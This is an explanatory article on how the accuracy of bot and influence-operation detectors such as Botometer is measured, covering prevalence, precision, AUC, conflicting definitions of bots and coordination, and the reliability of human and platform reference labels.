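# Measuring the accuracy of influence operation classifiers without reliable ground truth

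## How detectors work and how their accuracy is scored

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media, these operations use fake personas, automated accounts (bots) or real people posting to a common script. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that exploited Facebook to influence the 2016 US presidential election. After the case became public, Facebook began publishing reports on the abuse of its services, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026).

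Nobody can review millions of accounts by hand, so researchers and companies have written software to sort them. Here, a detector is any system that scores or flags accounts, groups or posts as bots, as coordinated or as part of an influence operation. Developers usually publish a detector with an accuracy figure, and understanding that figure requires knowing what the detector computes. The two main types are account classifiers and coordination detectors.

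### Judging accounts one at a time

An account classifier judges a single account from its own features. The most widely used is Botometer, which the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University built for Twitter (X since 2023) and has run since 2014. According to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for social scientists, the software fetches an account's 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mention it, and turns them into more than 1,000 numerical features, such as the length of the screen name, the age of the account, the time between posts and the count of adjectives in the tweets.

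An algorithm called a random forest learns what the numbers indicate from training data, a collection of accounts that somebody has already labelled "bot" or "human". It builds many decision trees, each a series of questions about an account's features that ends in a vote for one class. In the early versions, the score was the fraction of trees that voted "bot". The fourth version combines the outputs of a separate forest for each kind of bot and one for humans, but the score is still between 0 and 1. An account that scores 0.7 is more bot-like than one that scores 0.3. A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot, though many users read it that way.

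Turning a detector's score into a yes or no requires a threshold, the score above which an account is flagged. Botometer has no official threshold. The most common choice in the literature is 0.5, though some researchers use 0.7 or 0.8. The choice can reverse a finding. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's stock, then compared the share of tweets from likely bots. With a threshold of 0.5, both cryptocurrencies had a larger share than Apple; with 0.7, both had a smaller share. The threshold can also change the estimated share of bots substantially. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, scored 521,991 followers of German political parties. With a threshold of 0.5, 67% of them counted as bots; with 0.76, 51.8% did. They believed neither estimate and argued that a researcher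 can produce almost any share of bots by changing the threshold.

### Looking for groups

A coordination detector looks for groups of accounts whose behaviour is unusually alike, because some behaviour looks odd only when many accounts do it. One person changing a username is unremarkable, for example, but a group of accounts rotating the same usernames among themselves is unlikely to be a coincidence.

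*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for detecting coordinated accounts. The analyst guesses what independent users would rarely do and picks a trace of that behaviour to look for, such as the same links, the same images, or the same hashtags in the same order. The software connects each account to the items it shared. It then connects the accounts to each other, weights each connection by how much their items overlap, and keeps only the heaviest connections. The detector flags each cluster of accounts that remain connected.

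One of the cases Pacheco and colleagues studied concerned the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. The data covered 11,669 accounts, and the trace was the messages each account had retweeted. They left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets and weighted the retweets so that sharing an obscure message counted for much more than sharing a popular one. The similarity of two accounts ran from 0, for no retweets in common, to 1, for identical patterns. They kept the top 0.5% of connections and found two distinct groups, one retweeting messages in favour of the White Helmets and the other retweeting messages against them.

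This method needs no labelled training data, which is a large part of its appeal. It still has a threshold, but one that applies to the connections between accounts, and analysts set it at very different levels. *X under Musk's leadership*, a study of hate speech and inauthentic activity on the platform, kept the top 0.1% of similarities between accounts' reposts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) kept the top 0.001%, which reduced a dataset of 1.5 million accounts to 11 groups with 541 members.

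### Who uses detectors

Researchers are the heaviest users of bot detectors. Some study bots, while others remove bots from their data so that they can study people. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) counted 250.8 million queries about 99.2 million accounts in Botometer's server logs from September 2020 to June 2023. About 2% of requesters ran bulk sweeps, and they sent 97.5% of the queries. The other requesters include journalists and members of the public looking up accounts that had caught their attention.

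Botometer stopped live checks in the summer of 2023, after Twitter tightened access to its data, and returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, an archive of past scores. Researchers still use its scores. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used them to sort accounts that endorsed cancer misinformation into bots and humans, and repeated the sorting at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on the tool's five-point scale.

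Platforms rely more on the second family. According to *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, many takedowns relied mainly on near-simultaneous sharing of the same links to identify an operation and substantiate the charge. Outside researchers have run similar checks on Facebook with CooRnet, a program that finds which links spread most, who shared them and how fast. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread* is an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments have an interest too. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored the programme that supplied the data on the Israel-Hamas war.

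The harm from a wrong flag depends on how the detector is used. For a researcher studying a million accounts, it is one bad data point. If a platform acts on the flag or a newspaper publishes it, the account's owner may suffer considerable harm. Evaluating a detector therefore requires more than one measure of error.

### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

If the real status of every account (the ground truth) were known, each of a detector's decisions would have one of four outcomes. An account is positive if it is what the detector looks for, such as a bot. For a bot detector, a flagged bot is a true positive (TP), an unflagged bot is a false negative (FN), a flagged human is a false positive (FP), and an unflagged human is a true negative (TN). All the usual measures are calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

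- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of all positive accounts that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Specificity is the share of all negative accounts, here the humans, that it leaves unflagged: TN / (TN + FP). One minus specificity is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are positive: TP / (TP + FP).
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the whole population that is positive: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
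- F1 combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is low whenever either of them is low.
- Balanced accuracy is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure, but it is not very useful here. If 1% of accounts are bots, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

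Researchers do not always use these terms consistently, and "false positive rate" is usually the one misused. Yang and colleagues describe a threshold above which 10% of accounts carry the label "human", and call this a false positive rate of 10%. By the definitions above, that figure is one minus precision. The false positive rate is the share of all humans in the population that the detector flags, and the two numbers can be very different.

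### Why precision depends on prevalence

Sensitivity and specificity each describe how the detector treats one kind of account. A person looking at a flagged account wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the flag is right, and that is precision. To get from the one to the other, write π for prevalence, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, and take N accounts. There are πN positives, of which the detector flags πsN. There are (1 − π)N negatives, of which it wrongly flags the fraction 1 − c, or (1 − π)(1 − c)N. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

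precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 classifies 100,000 accounts from each of two populations, one with 15% bots and the other with 1%.

| | 15% bots | 1% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in the population | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 12,000 | 800 |
| False negatives | 3,000 | 200 |
| False positives | 4,250 | 4,950 |
| True negatives | 80,750 | 94,050 |
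| Precision | 74% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Plain accuracy | 92.8% | 94.9% |

About three in four flags are correct in the first population, but only one in seven is correct in the second, even though the detector is the same and its overall accuracy is higher.

The reason is easiest to see in odds. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by s / (1 − c), which is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. Starting odds of 15 to 85 become nearly 3 to 1, and starting odds of 1 to 99 become about 1 to 6. Higher sensitivity would hardly help, because even a detector that caught every bot would have a precision of only 17% in the population with 1% bots. To get back to 74% there, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

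Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the population it is used on. Accounts that a journalist looks up because they have been behaving strangely probably include a higher proportion of bots than the followers of a political party do, so the same tool's flags should be right more often for the journalist than for a researcher who runs it on every follower.

### Why AUC does not

Developers most often quote the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The name stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate across all thresholds. Because the AUC does not require choosing a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors.

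AUC also does not depend on prevalence. It compares the scores of a randomly chosen bot and a randomly chosen human, so it is the same whether there are 15,000 bots or 1,000, as long as the distribution of their scores does not change. The axes of the ROC curve do not depend on prevalence either, because sensitivity is calculated only from bots and the false positive rate only from humans. The detector in the table therefore has the same AUC in both populations.

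Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, showed the effect with real scores from Botometer's third version. About 40% of their 4,134 accounts were bots. When they resampled these into a set of 100,000 accounts with 15% bots, the AUC stayed at 0.85, but the area under the precision-sensitivity curve fell from 0.77 to 0.50. At a threshold of 0.76, taken from an earlier study of German party followers, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. Those numbers imply a specificity of about 97.5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be roughly 8% if 1% of accounts were bots.

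The 15% figure is itself shaky. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) trace it to a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that this estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer, with no manual check of the results. Interpreting a detector's flags requires knowing how common bots are, but this estimate was made by counting flags.

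### The missing column

Every measure above is calculated from the four counts, which can't be filled in without knowing which accounts are really positive. For most accounts, only the operator knows for certain, and the operator of a covert campaign has good reason not to tell. Mannocci and colleagues note that a ground truth of coordinated users is frequently unavailable. Bot detectors are also hard to score because researchers do not agree on what a bot is.

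Checking by hand fills at most part of the gap. For three of their cases, Pacheco and colleagues inspected accounts in the flagged clusters and worked out what fraction was really coordinated. This gives an estimate of precision that is only as good as the inspectors' judgement. It doesn't measure sensitivity, because the missed accounts are among the unflagged ones. In the 1% example above, 200 of the 94,250 unflagged accounts are missed bots, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would contain about two on average.

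Developers score a detector against reference labels, which are the best available verdicts on a set of accounts and may be wrong. Botometer's fourth version has an AUC of 0.99 measured this way. That figure measures how well its scores agree with the labels, and how well they agree with the truth depends on where the labels came from.

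## What counts as a bot, coordination or an influence operation

Whoever assigns a reference label to an account has to know what the category includes and excludes. The four categories that matter here often overlap, and people tend to confuse them.

- Automation means that software carries out some or all of an account's actions.
- Coordination means that several accounts act together, because their owners agreed to, because someone instructs them or because one person runs them all.
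- Inauthenticity means that an account misrepresents who is behind it.
- An influence operation, as before, is organised persuasion that hides who is behind it.

### Each can occur without the others

Automation is often open and harmless. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. Most were benevolent, such as one that wrote dialogue in the style of Shakespeare and another that posted information about anime. The sample probably overstates the share of benevolent bots, because it includes only accounts on which users had cast at least ten votes, and covert bots may disappear before they collect that many.

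Coordination does not require software or false names. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit joined forces against hedge funds that had bet that GameStop shares would fall, and the price soared. Mannocci and colleagues give this as one of many examples of open coordination.

A person with an invented profile can be inauthentic while acting alone and having no interest in politics. It is less clear when hiding a name becomes inauthentic. Mannocci and colleagues classify Arab Spring protesters who hid their identities from government surveillance as inauthentic but harmless. X's policy on deceptive activity, *Authenticity* (2025), permits pseudonyms and bans invented identities only when people use them to disrupt or deceive.

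An influence operation by definition involves some concealment, but the accounts that carry its messages may be neither automated nor fake. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes two campaigns in sub-Saharan Africa, probably run on behalf of people in Russia, that hired local freelance social media managers. The freelancers worked from their own accounts, and in most cases Meta had no evidence that they knew of the Russian backing. One campaign also bought advertisements from established local media outlets. Such an outlet is genuine, and its only link to the operation may be a single sale.

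### Definitions of a bot

Researchers disagree about how much automation makes a bot, and whether automation alone is enough. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) described a social bot as an algorithm that produces content, interacts with people and tries to emulate them. The five researchers who wrote it also built the first version of Botometer, but the team's later definitions do not require bots to imitate people. The chapter *Social Bots* (Yang and colleagues) defines them as accounts "controlled in part by algorithms". *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), co-written by two of Botometer's developers, uses "totally or partially automated".

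Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, uses a stricter definition, which requires software to control the account "predominantly or completely". If software publishes a quarter of an account's posts, the account is a bot under Cresci and colleagues' definition but not under Ferrara's.

Other definitions also require a purpose. Some of those collected in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) require a hostile controller. Gallwitz and Kreil used a definition they considered typical, in which social bots are automated accounts that use artificial intelligence to steer discussions and promote ideas or products. They reported that none of the hundreds of Botometer-flagged accounts they inspected met this definition. The choice of definition may explain some of the gap between that result and Botometer's published accuracy. An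 account that automatically posts the weather is a bot under Cresci and colleagues' definition, but not under the one Gallwitz and Kreil used.

Software can automate writing, posting or both. A person can write a message that software publishes, or paste in a message that software wrote. X's product lead, Nikita Bier, warned in February 2026 that accounts without a human tapping on the screen could face suspension, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. That test concerns only posting, so it would catch a scheduled message that a person wrote and miss a machine-written one that a person pasted. It also seems stricter than X's *Automation rules* (2026), which permit automated posts for information, entertainment or novelty, although AI reply bots need prior approval.

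### Definitions of coordination

In everyday use, coordination involves a shared aim, but an outside observer sees only what accounts do. Many researchers therefore define coordination by how similarly accounts behave. The definitions that Mannocci and colleagues collected include a "surprising lack of independence" between users and a count of how often two accounts behaved alike. At least one other definition requires shared intent. Two strangers who repost the same breaking news are slightly coordinated by the count of similar actions, but not coordinated if the definition requires intent.

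Mannocci and colleagues observe that these definitions seem to follow from the detection techniques. This is a problem for measuring accuracy, because if coordination simply means similarity above a threshold, a program that computes the similarity correctly is 100% accurate by definition. Such a program can be wrong only if coordination means something more than measured similarity, such as an agreement between the account owners or a common operator. Mannocci and colleagues describe coordination by its actors, actions and intent, and separate authenticity, harmfulness, degree of organisation and change over time. Another option is to define coordination as more similarity than chance would produce, which requires a statistical model of independent behaviour.

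### Definitions of deceptive operations

Platforms write definitions so that their staff can enforce them. The table below gives their main terms as Mannocci and colleagues report them. The exception is Meta's current wording, which comes from its policy page *Inauthentic Behavior*, where the log of changes is undated.

| Platform | Term | What makes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Pages or people work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing |
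| Facebook, 2019 | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Several accounts, pages or groups mislead people or Facebook, with fake accounts central to the effort |
| Meta, current | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | A sophisticated deception relies on false identities, and its operators try to evade detection or appear authentic |
| Twitter, 2018 | Information operation | People take part in manipulation reliably attributable to a government or state-linked actor |
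| Twitter, 2021 | Coordinated harmful activity | Coordinated activity causes harm on and off the platform |
| TikTok, 2023 | Covert influence operation | A network misleads people or TikTok's systems and tries to influence public discussion |

The definitions differ on whether the operators must have a political aim. Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that coordinated inauthentic behaviour typically aims to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, while other inauthentic behaviour is often about money. Gleicher warned that spammers who use political topics as bait can look like an influence operation. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later made the aim of manipulating public debate an explicit condition but has since removed it. TikTok's definition still includes an attempt to influence public discussion. A well-disguised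 commercial network could therefore meet Meta's current definition but not TikTok's.

Platform definitions also differ on whether a state must be involved. Twitter's 2018 definition required a link to a government or state-linked actor, which would exclude a domestic campaign by a private firm. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers both foreign and domestic operations, and the company bases enforcement on deceptive behaviour rather than on what a network posts.

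Such differences have led platforms to opposite conclusions about the same campaign. Spamouflage was a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong pro-democracy movement that spread over several platforms. According to Mannocci and colleagues, Google labelled it an influence operation and Twitter labelled it an information operation. Reddit recognised its content as low-quality and one-sided but did not consider the activity a violation of its rules. A detector that flagged the Spamouflage accounts on Reddit would therefore have been correct by Twitter's standard but not by Reddit's.

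### Hard cases

Suppose a politician's staff set up software that copies each of the politician's posts from another site to X, which X permits. The account is at least partly automated, so it is a bot by the Botometer team's definition, but it deceives nobody and the words are the politician's own. Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts that cross-post through apps as human. Cresci and colleagues criticised this and similar labels because the developers of many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot. The better label depends on the study, since a researcher who removes bots to study political speech would lose a real speaker.

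An automated account that posts generated pictures and has a profile identifying it as a program is a bot under any definition that requires only automation, but not under definitions that also require an attempt to pass as human. Flagging it would be correct in a study of automation and a false positive in a study of manipulation.

Paid human commenters may be the core of an influence operation, yet a bot detector is right to leave them unflagged. *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data* (Jahn and Rendsvig, 2023) treats behaviour that an operation dictates as inauthentic whether software or an instructed human carries it out, since it may not reflect what the person believes. X bans paying people to inflate replies, likes and other engagement. It is less clear whether Meta's rules cover paid commenters who use their own names, because Meta now describes inauthentic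 behaviour as deception about identity or the origin of an audience, and has dropped an earlier clause about misleading people over the popularity of content.

Fans and activists often coordinate their posts openly. X's rules allow people to coordinate authentically in support of a cause but ban repeated posting of nearly identical messages. An activist group that asks its members to post a set text several times a day falls under both rules. Fans may also post the same things without planning to, in which case their posts are similar but not coordinated in the sense of shared intent.

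State media outlets that publish one agency's report within minutes of each other produce the same pattern of near-simultaneous, identical posts as a covert network. Private newspapers that share a news agency also publish matching text. If the state outlets all openly belong to the government, Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour does not apply because there is no false identity. Twitter's 2018 definition did not mention concealment, so whether it applies depends on whether one regards the coverage as manipulation. If some of the state outlets pose as independent newspapers, the case becomes an influence operation, even if the posts do not change.

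A sincere user who repeats an operation's message is not part of the operation, even if the user's post matches an operative's word for word. In its 2026 report, Meta describes a Russian campaign that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative. Other readers could have shared the same articles for their own reasons. Both shares have the same content for a detector that scores posts, but only the operative is a positive for one that scores accounts. A study therefore has to specify whether it labels posts or accounts.

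### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Researchers lack ground truth in three quite different situations.

Sometimes the fact exists but is hidden, such as who pays an account. Jahn and Rendsvig collected 30 days of likes on tweets about Danish politics and found several large groups of accounts that had liked exactly the same tweets. They knew where some groups came from because they had bought those likes from vendors themselves. For the rest, they could not tell whether the users happened to agree or somebody had directed them. A platform's login records, a payment record or a confession might reveal the answer for each group.

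Analysts sometimes disagree about a case even when they know every relevant fact, because the category has no clear boundary. Two people could read a complete log of a half-automated account (often called a cyborg), see which posts software had published, and still disagree about whether to call it a bot. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 accounts, software runs 100 completely, publishes a quarter of the posts on another 150 and plays no part in the remaining 750. A detector flags all 100 fully automated accounts and 50 of the partly automated ones.

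| | Any automation makes a bot | Software must do most of the posting |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in the population | 250 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 94% |
| Precision | 100% | 67% |

Neither column contains a factual mistake, and more information about the accounts would not show which is right. One remedy is to agree on a cut-off. Another, which Cresci and colleagues recommend, is to score the degree of automation instead of requiring a yes-or-no label.

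A label can also depend on a judgement of legitimacy. Mannocci and colleagues describe how teenagers on TikTok organised in June 2020 to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and later cancel. This inflated the expected attendance, and the rally had many empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since the teenagers did not use fake accounts or aim to mislead Facebook users. Someone judging by the harm to the event could reach a different verdict. A boycott can likewise seem harmful to its target and justified to its supporters. Labelling such cases requires choosing a norm, and the resulting accuracy figure measures agreement with that norm.

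Two annotators may disagree about an account because a fact is hidden, the category is vague, they have different views of what is legitimate, or one of them made a mistake. More investigation helps with hidden facts and mistakes, but has little effect on vague categories or disputes over legitimacy.

### Can a detector be accurate if its category is undefined?

There is an argument that the usual accuracy figures have no meaning for such categories. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

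1. Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision are all ratios of counts of right and wrong decisions.
2. A decision about an account is right only if it matches the account's real status, positive or negative.
3. An account has a real status only if the definition of the category assigns it one.
4. "Bot" and "influence operation", as people use them, assign no agreed status to many accounts.
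5. For a population that contains such accounts, the counts do not exist, and neither do the ratios.

The first two steps follow from the definitions of the measures. The third could be wrong if "bot" has an exact boundary that nobody has found yet, but it is hard to see what would set that boundary other than how people use the word. The conflicts between published definitions support the fourth.

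The conclusion is too strong, however, because most categories also have clear cases. In the example above, 850 of the 1,000 accounts are clear, and the detector is right about all of them. Depending on how one labels the other 150, its accuracy lies between 85% and 100%, its precision between 67% and 100%, and its sensitivity between 50% and 100%. Such ranges can be too wide to be useful when clear positives are rare. If only 10 accounts were fully automated, and the detector still flagged 50 of the 150 partly automated ones, its precision could be between 17% and 100%.

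A developer can also avoid the problem by measuring a narrow target, even if the broad concept has no agreed boundary. "Software published at least half of this account's posts in March" is either true or false of every account that posted that month. So is "this account belonged to the network that Meta removed on a given date". Evaluators may not be able to find the answer, but there is one, so the argument no longer applies. Cresci and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators should score a detector against its developers' definition, or be very clear about how their own definition differs.

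Letting developers choose what their detector targets works, but they can choose an easy target, and the people who use the detector may care about something else. For example, a newspaper that reports on "Russian trolls" learns little from a detector's accuracy at recognising scheduled posts. Cresci and colleagues accept that evaluators also need to test a detector on bots unlike those it was designed for.

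### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept people use it to measure. Accuracy measures how often a detector's decisions match the labels. A detector can match every label and still have poor construct validity if the labels or scores do not represent that concept.

*BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) presented the tool that became Botometer as a measure of how closely an account resembles the known characteristics of social bots. A person who posts on a rigid schedule may resemble known bots, and a new kind of bot may not, so resemblance is only a proxy for automation. Automation is in turn only a proxy for inauthenticity, and inauthenticity for membership of an influence operation, so each step needs separate evidence.

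Mannocci and colleagues describe bot scores as a common way to estimate how inauthentic a coordinated group is. Even if the scores measured automation perfectly, this method would rate a group of declared art bots as inauthentic and a group of paid commenters with fake names as authentic.

There are two main ways to check construct validity. The score should agree with independent evidence of the same concept, such as login records that show a common operator. It should not rise with things that merely accompany the concept, such as heavy posting, political enthusiasm or reliance on the same news agency. Hard cases such as fan clubs and local newspapers are useful for this second check. If a detector of influence operations scores them as high as covert networks, it is measuring similarity, even if it agrees well with its labels.

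## Where the labels come from and how reliable they are

Some developers collect accounts in a way that seems to settle their status, for example by buying fake followers. Others ask people to judge accounts one at a time, or adopt a platform's judgement. Any of these methods can produce wrong labels. They can also leave out whole classes of accounts, in which case the accuracy figure applies only to accounts like those collected, even if every label is right.

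### Labels that follow from how researchers found the accounts

A honeypot is an account that researchers set up as bait, expecting that mostly spammers will approach it. Botometer's training data included a large set of accounts caught by honeypots in Twitter's early years, which the collectors called "content polluters". Gallwitz and Kreil point out that these accounts were the largest group of "bots" in the training data, yet the original study had not claimed that they were automated. A person who sends advertisements to strangers by hand may also contact a honeypot, so the label is evidence of spamming, not automation. Honeypots also miss accounts that choose their targets carefully, as an operative trying to reach voters in one state would.

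Buying followers from a vendor leaves little doubt that the accounts are for sale, though some may be hijacked accounts of real people. The larger problem is that researchers get only what vendors sell. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) describe buying 3,351 followers from three online markets in April 2013. When they checked later, Twitter had suspended 73.5% of the bought followers but less than 5% of each of three groups of more elaborate spambots. A detector that does well on bought followers may therefore have learned to catch the easiest accounts.

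Labels for self-declared bots are almost certainly right, because the owners have announced that the accounts are bots. But these owners have little reason to make their accounts look human, so the accounts are a poor guide to covert ones. Botometer missed many bots even when they were self-declared. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that it rated 60.7% of the bots listed on the directory Botwiki as human, along with 36% of those on a list from the magazine *New Scientist*.

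Researchers also need accounts that they can label "human", and they often choose those of public figures, such as senators. Cresci and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Misconceptions* that teams of social media managers usually run these accounts through dedicated software, so "human" may be the wrong label if any partial automation counts as automated. Public figures also post very differently from ordinary users.

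For the 2017 study, researchers identified human accounts differently, by sending random Twitter users a simple question and checking the replies by hand. They classified as human all 3,474 users who answered. The sample was made up of ordinary users, but only those willing to answer a stranger. The method also depended on bots being unable to reply sensibly, which is no longer safe to assume now that language models can hold a conversation.

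### How well people recognise bots

Many labels come from a person looking at a profile and deciding how to classify it. To find out how good these decisions are, Cresci and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers to classify accounts the researchers had already labelled.

The accounts came in three groups. The older spambots were simple programs that kept posting job offers. The newer ones, which the researchers called social spambots, were much better disguised. Almost 1,000 of them were used to promote a candidate in the 2014 mayoral election in Rome, who had hired a marketing firm. These accounts had thousands of followers, stolen photographs and invented biographies, and they posted a few harmless tweets a day. Whenever the candidate posted a tweet, they all retweeted it within minutes. Other social spambots promoted a phone app or products on Amazon. The third group was genuine users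 who had answered the question.

The researchers recruited 247 people from 42 countries through CrowdFlower, a site that pays people for small tasks. All were Twitter users and had to answer more than 70% of the hidden test questions correctly. Three people judged each account, and the majority decided its label. Of the 4,428 accounts at the start, 142 became unavailable during the experiment.

| | Accounts | Majority was right | Share right | Fleiss' kappa |
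|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 | 91% | 0.007 |
| Newer spambots | 1,393 | 328 | 24% | 0.186 |
| Genuine users | 1,377 | 1,267 | 92% | 0.410 |

Crowd workers mistook about three in four of the newer spambots for people. The hidden test questions did not prevent this because they used older spambots, genuine users and accounts that were no longer available.

The labels for the newer spambots were also human judgements, so the 24% is strictly a rate of agreement with the researchers. But the researchers had more evidence, because they compared the accounts' timelines. Somebody looking at a single profile could not see that hundreds of others were retweeting the same posts at the same time. The researchers also certified only about half of the candidate's retweeters as bots.

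### Why agreement does not show that annotators are right

Studies often defend their labels by reporting how much the annotators agreed. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column of the table, measures how much more they agreed than they would have by chance, given how often they chose each answer. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The crowd's kappa was higher on the newer spambots, which it mostly got wrong, than on the older ones, which it mostly got right.

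The very low kappa for the older spambots is partly a product of the formula, which can give a low value even when the labels are good. If each annotator independently recognises 81% of these spambots, the majority of three is right about 91% of the time, and any two annotators agree on about 69% of the accounts. Because most of the answers are "spambot", chance alone would produce that much agreement, so kappa is zero.

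Adding annotators can also make labels less accurate. If each annotator independently recognises only 32% of the newer spambots, a majority of three is right 24% of the time, as in the experiment. A majority of five is right only 19% of the time, and accuracy on these bots approaches zero as more annotators are added. Majority voting helps only when the typical annotator is right more often than wrong. Kappa measures only how much annotators agree, so it can't show whether they are usually right.

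Annotators who rely on the same misleading cue, such as a borrowed profile photograph, will also agree, even if their labels are wrong. In an opinion piece for HuffPost, two disinformation researchers examined an account that CNN had reported as suspicious, partly because its profile photograph showed a Brazilian model. They found no convincing evidence that a foreign actor ran the account and some evidence that the user was genuine, and they noted that a borrowed photograph proves very little. Twitter likewise warned people not to assume that an account with a strange name is a bot.

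### Political bias

Annotators' politics can affect their labels too. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts belonged to humans or bots. Among participants who were more familiar with Twitter, the results supported the hypothesis that people are more suspicious of ambiguous accounts whose opinions they disagree with. This is worrying for labelling because researchers prefer experienced annotators.

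Vierjahn (2021), in *Don't Agree?*, describes the wider project, three online surveys with about 600 participants from the United States. People became suspicious of profiles that looked highly automated, but tolerated this more if the profile shared their politics. They used bot-checking software mostly to confirm an opinion they already held.

Partisan bias in judging whether an account is a bot may differ between parties. In *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots* (2021), Yan, Yang and colleagues showed 656 people profiles with partisan personas. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, and Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) also found that partisan leanings explained systematic errors in people's judgements of bots.

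A panel that leans one way politically will tend to mislabel more accounts on the other side as bots, and a majority vote will not remove these errors. A balanced panel can cancel some of them. If the rest remain, a detector trained on the labels may treat ordinary political opinions as signs of automation.

All of these experiments used profiles from before language models became common. In a 2025 Turing test by Jones and Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program, then said which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Profiles differ from chats because they include a posting history, but natural writing is now little evidence that an account belongs to a person.

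### TwiBot-22

TwiBot-22, a dataset of a million Twitter accounts, was the largest benchmark for bot detection when it came out. All of its labels derive from the judgement of 17 people. Feng, Tan and colleagues collected the accounts in early 2022, starting from the account of a machine learning conference and following links between users. They then picked 1,000 accounts at random and had five members of their research group judge each one, with a majority vote deciding the label.

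To label the rest, they divided the 1,000 accounts into 800 for training and 200 for testing. They trained seven classifiers on the 800 and wrote eight simple rules based on signals such as spam keywords and whether Twitter had verified the account. They discarded the least certain 40% of each classifier's predictions. A program called Snorkel estimated how reliable each of the 15 classifiers and rules was and combined their votes. They then trained another classifier on the combined votes and used its output as the label for every account.

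These labels matched the experts' on 90.5% of the 200 test accounts. Only 14% of the million accounts are labeled "bot", so if the test accounts had the same mix, a program that labeled every account "human" would have matched the experts about 86% of the time. The test set would have included about 28 bots, so if ten of the 19 mismatches were bots labeled "human", the labels' sensitivity would be only 64%. If the 9.5% mismatch rate held across the whole dataset, the experts would disagree with about 95,000 labels.

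The 90.5% also measures how well the labels match the experts' judgments, which may themselves be wrong. The experts judged one account at a time, as the crowd did in 2017 when it missed most of the newer spambots. They had more experience of bot research than that crowd, but nobody has shown how much this helps with well-disguised accounts.

### Takedown archives

The main reference labels for influence operations come from takedown archives, which are platforms' published records of accounts they removed and attributed to an operation. Platforms can see things that outsiders can't, such as login addresses, phone numbers and shared devices, so an archive is better evidence of a common operator than any judgement based on public profiles. Twitter wrote that a staff team handled the hard cases, including whether an account was automated or belonged to a real person paid to behave like a bot,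 and sometimes consulted investigative journalists.

However, archives have serious weaknesses as labels. Platforms rarely disclose the evidence or criteria they used for an individual account, partly because doing so would help operators avoid detection. A researcher therefore can't tell whether an account was included because someone logged in to it from an operator's office or because it behaved like other accounts in the archive.

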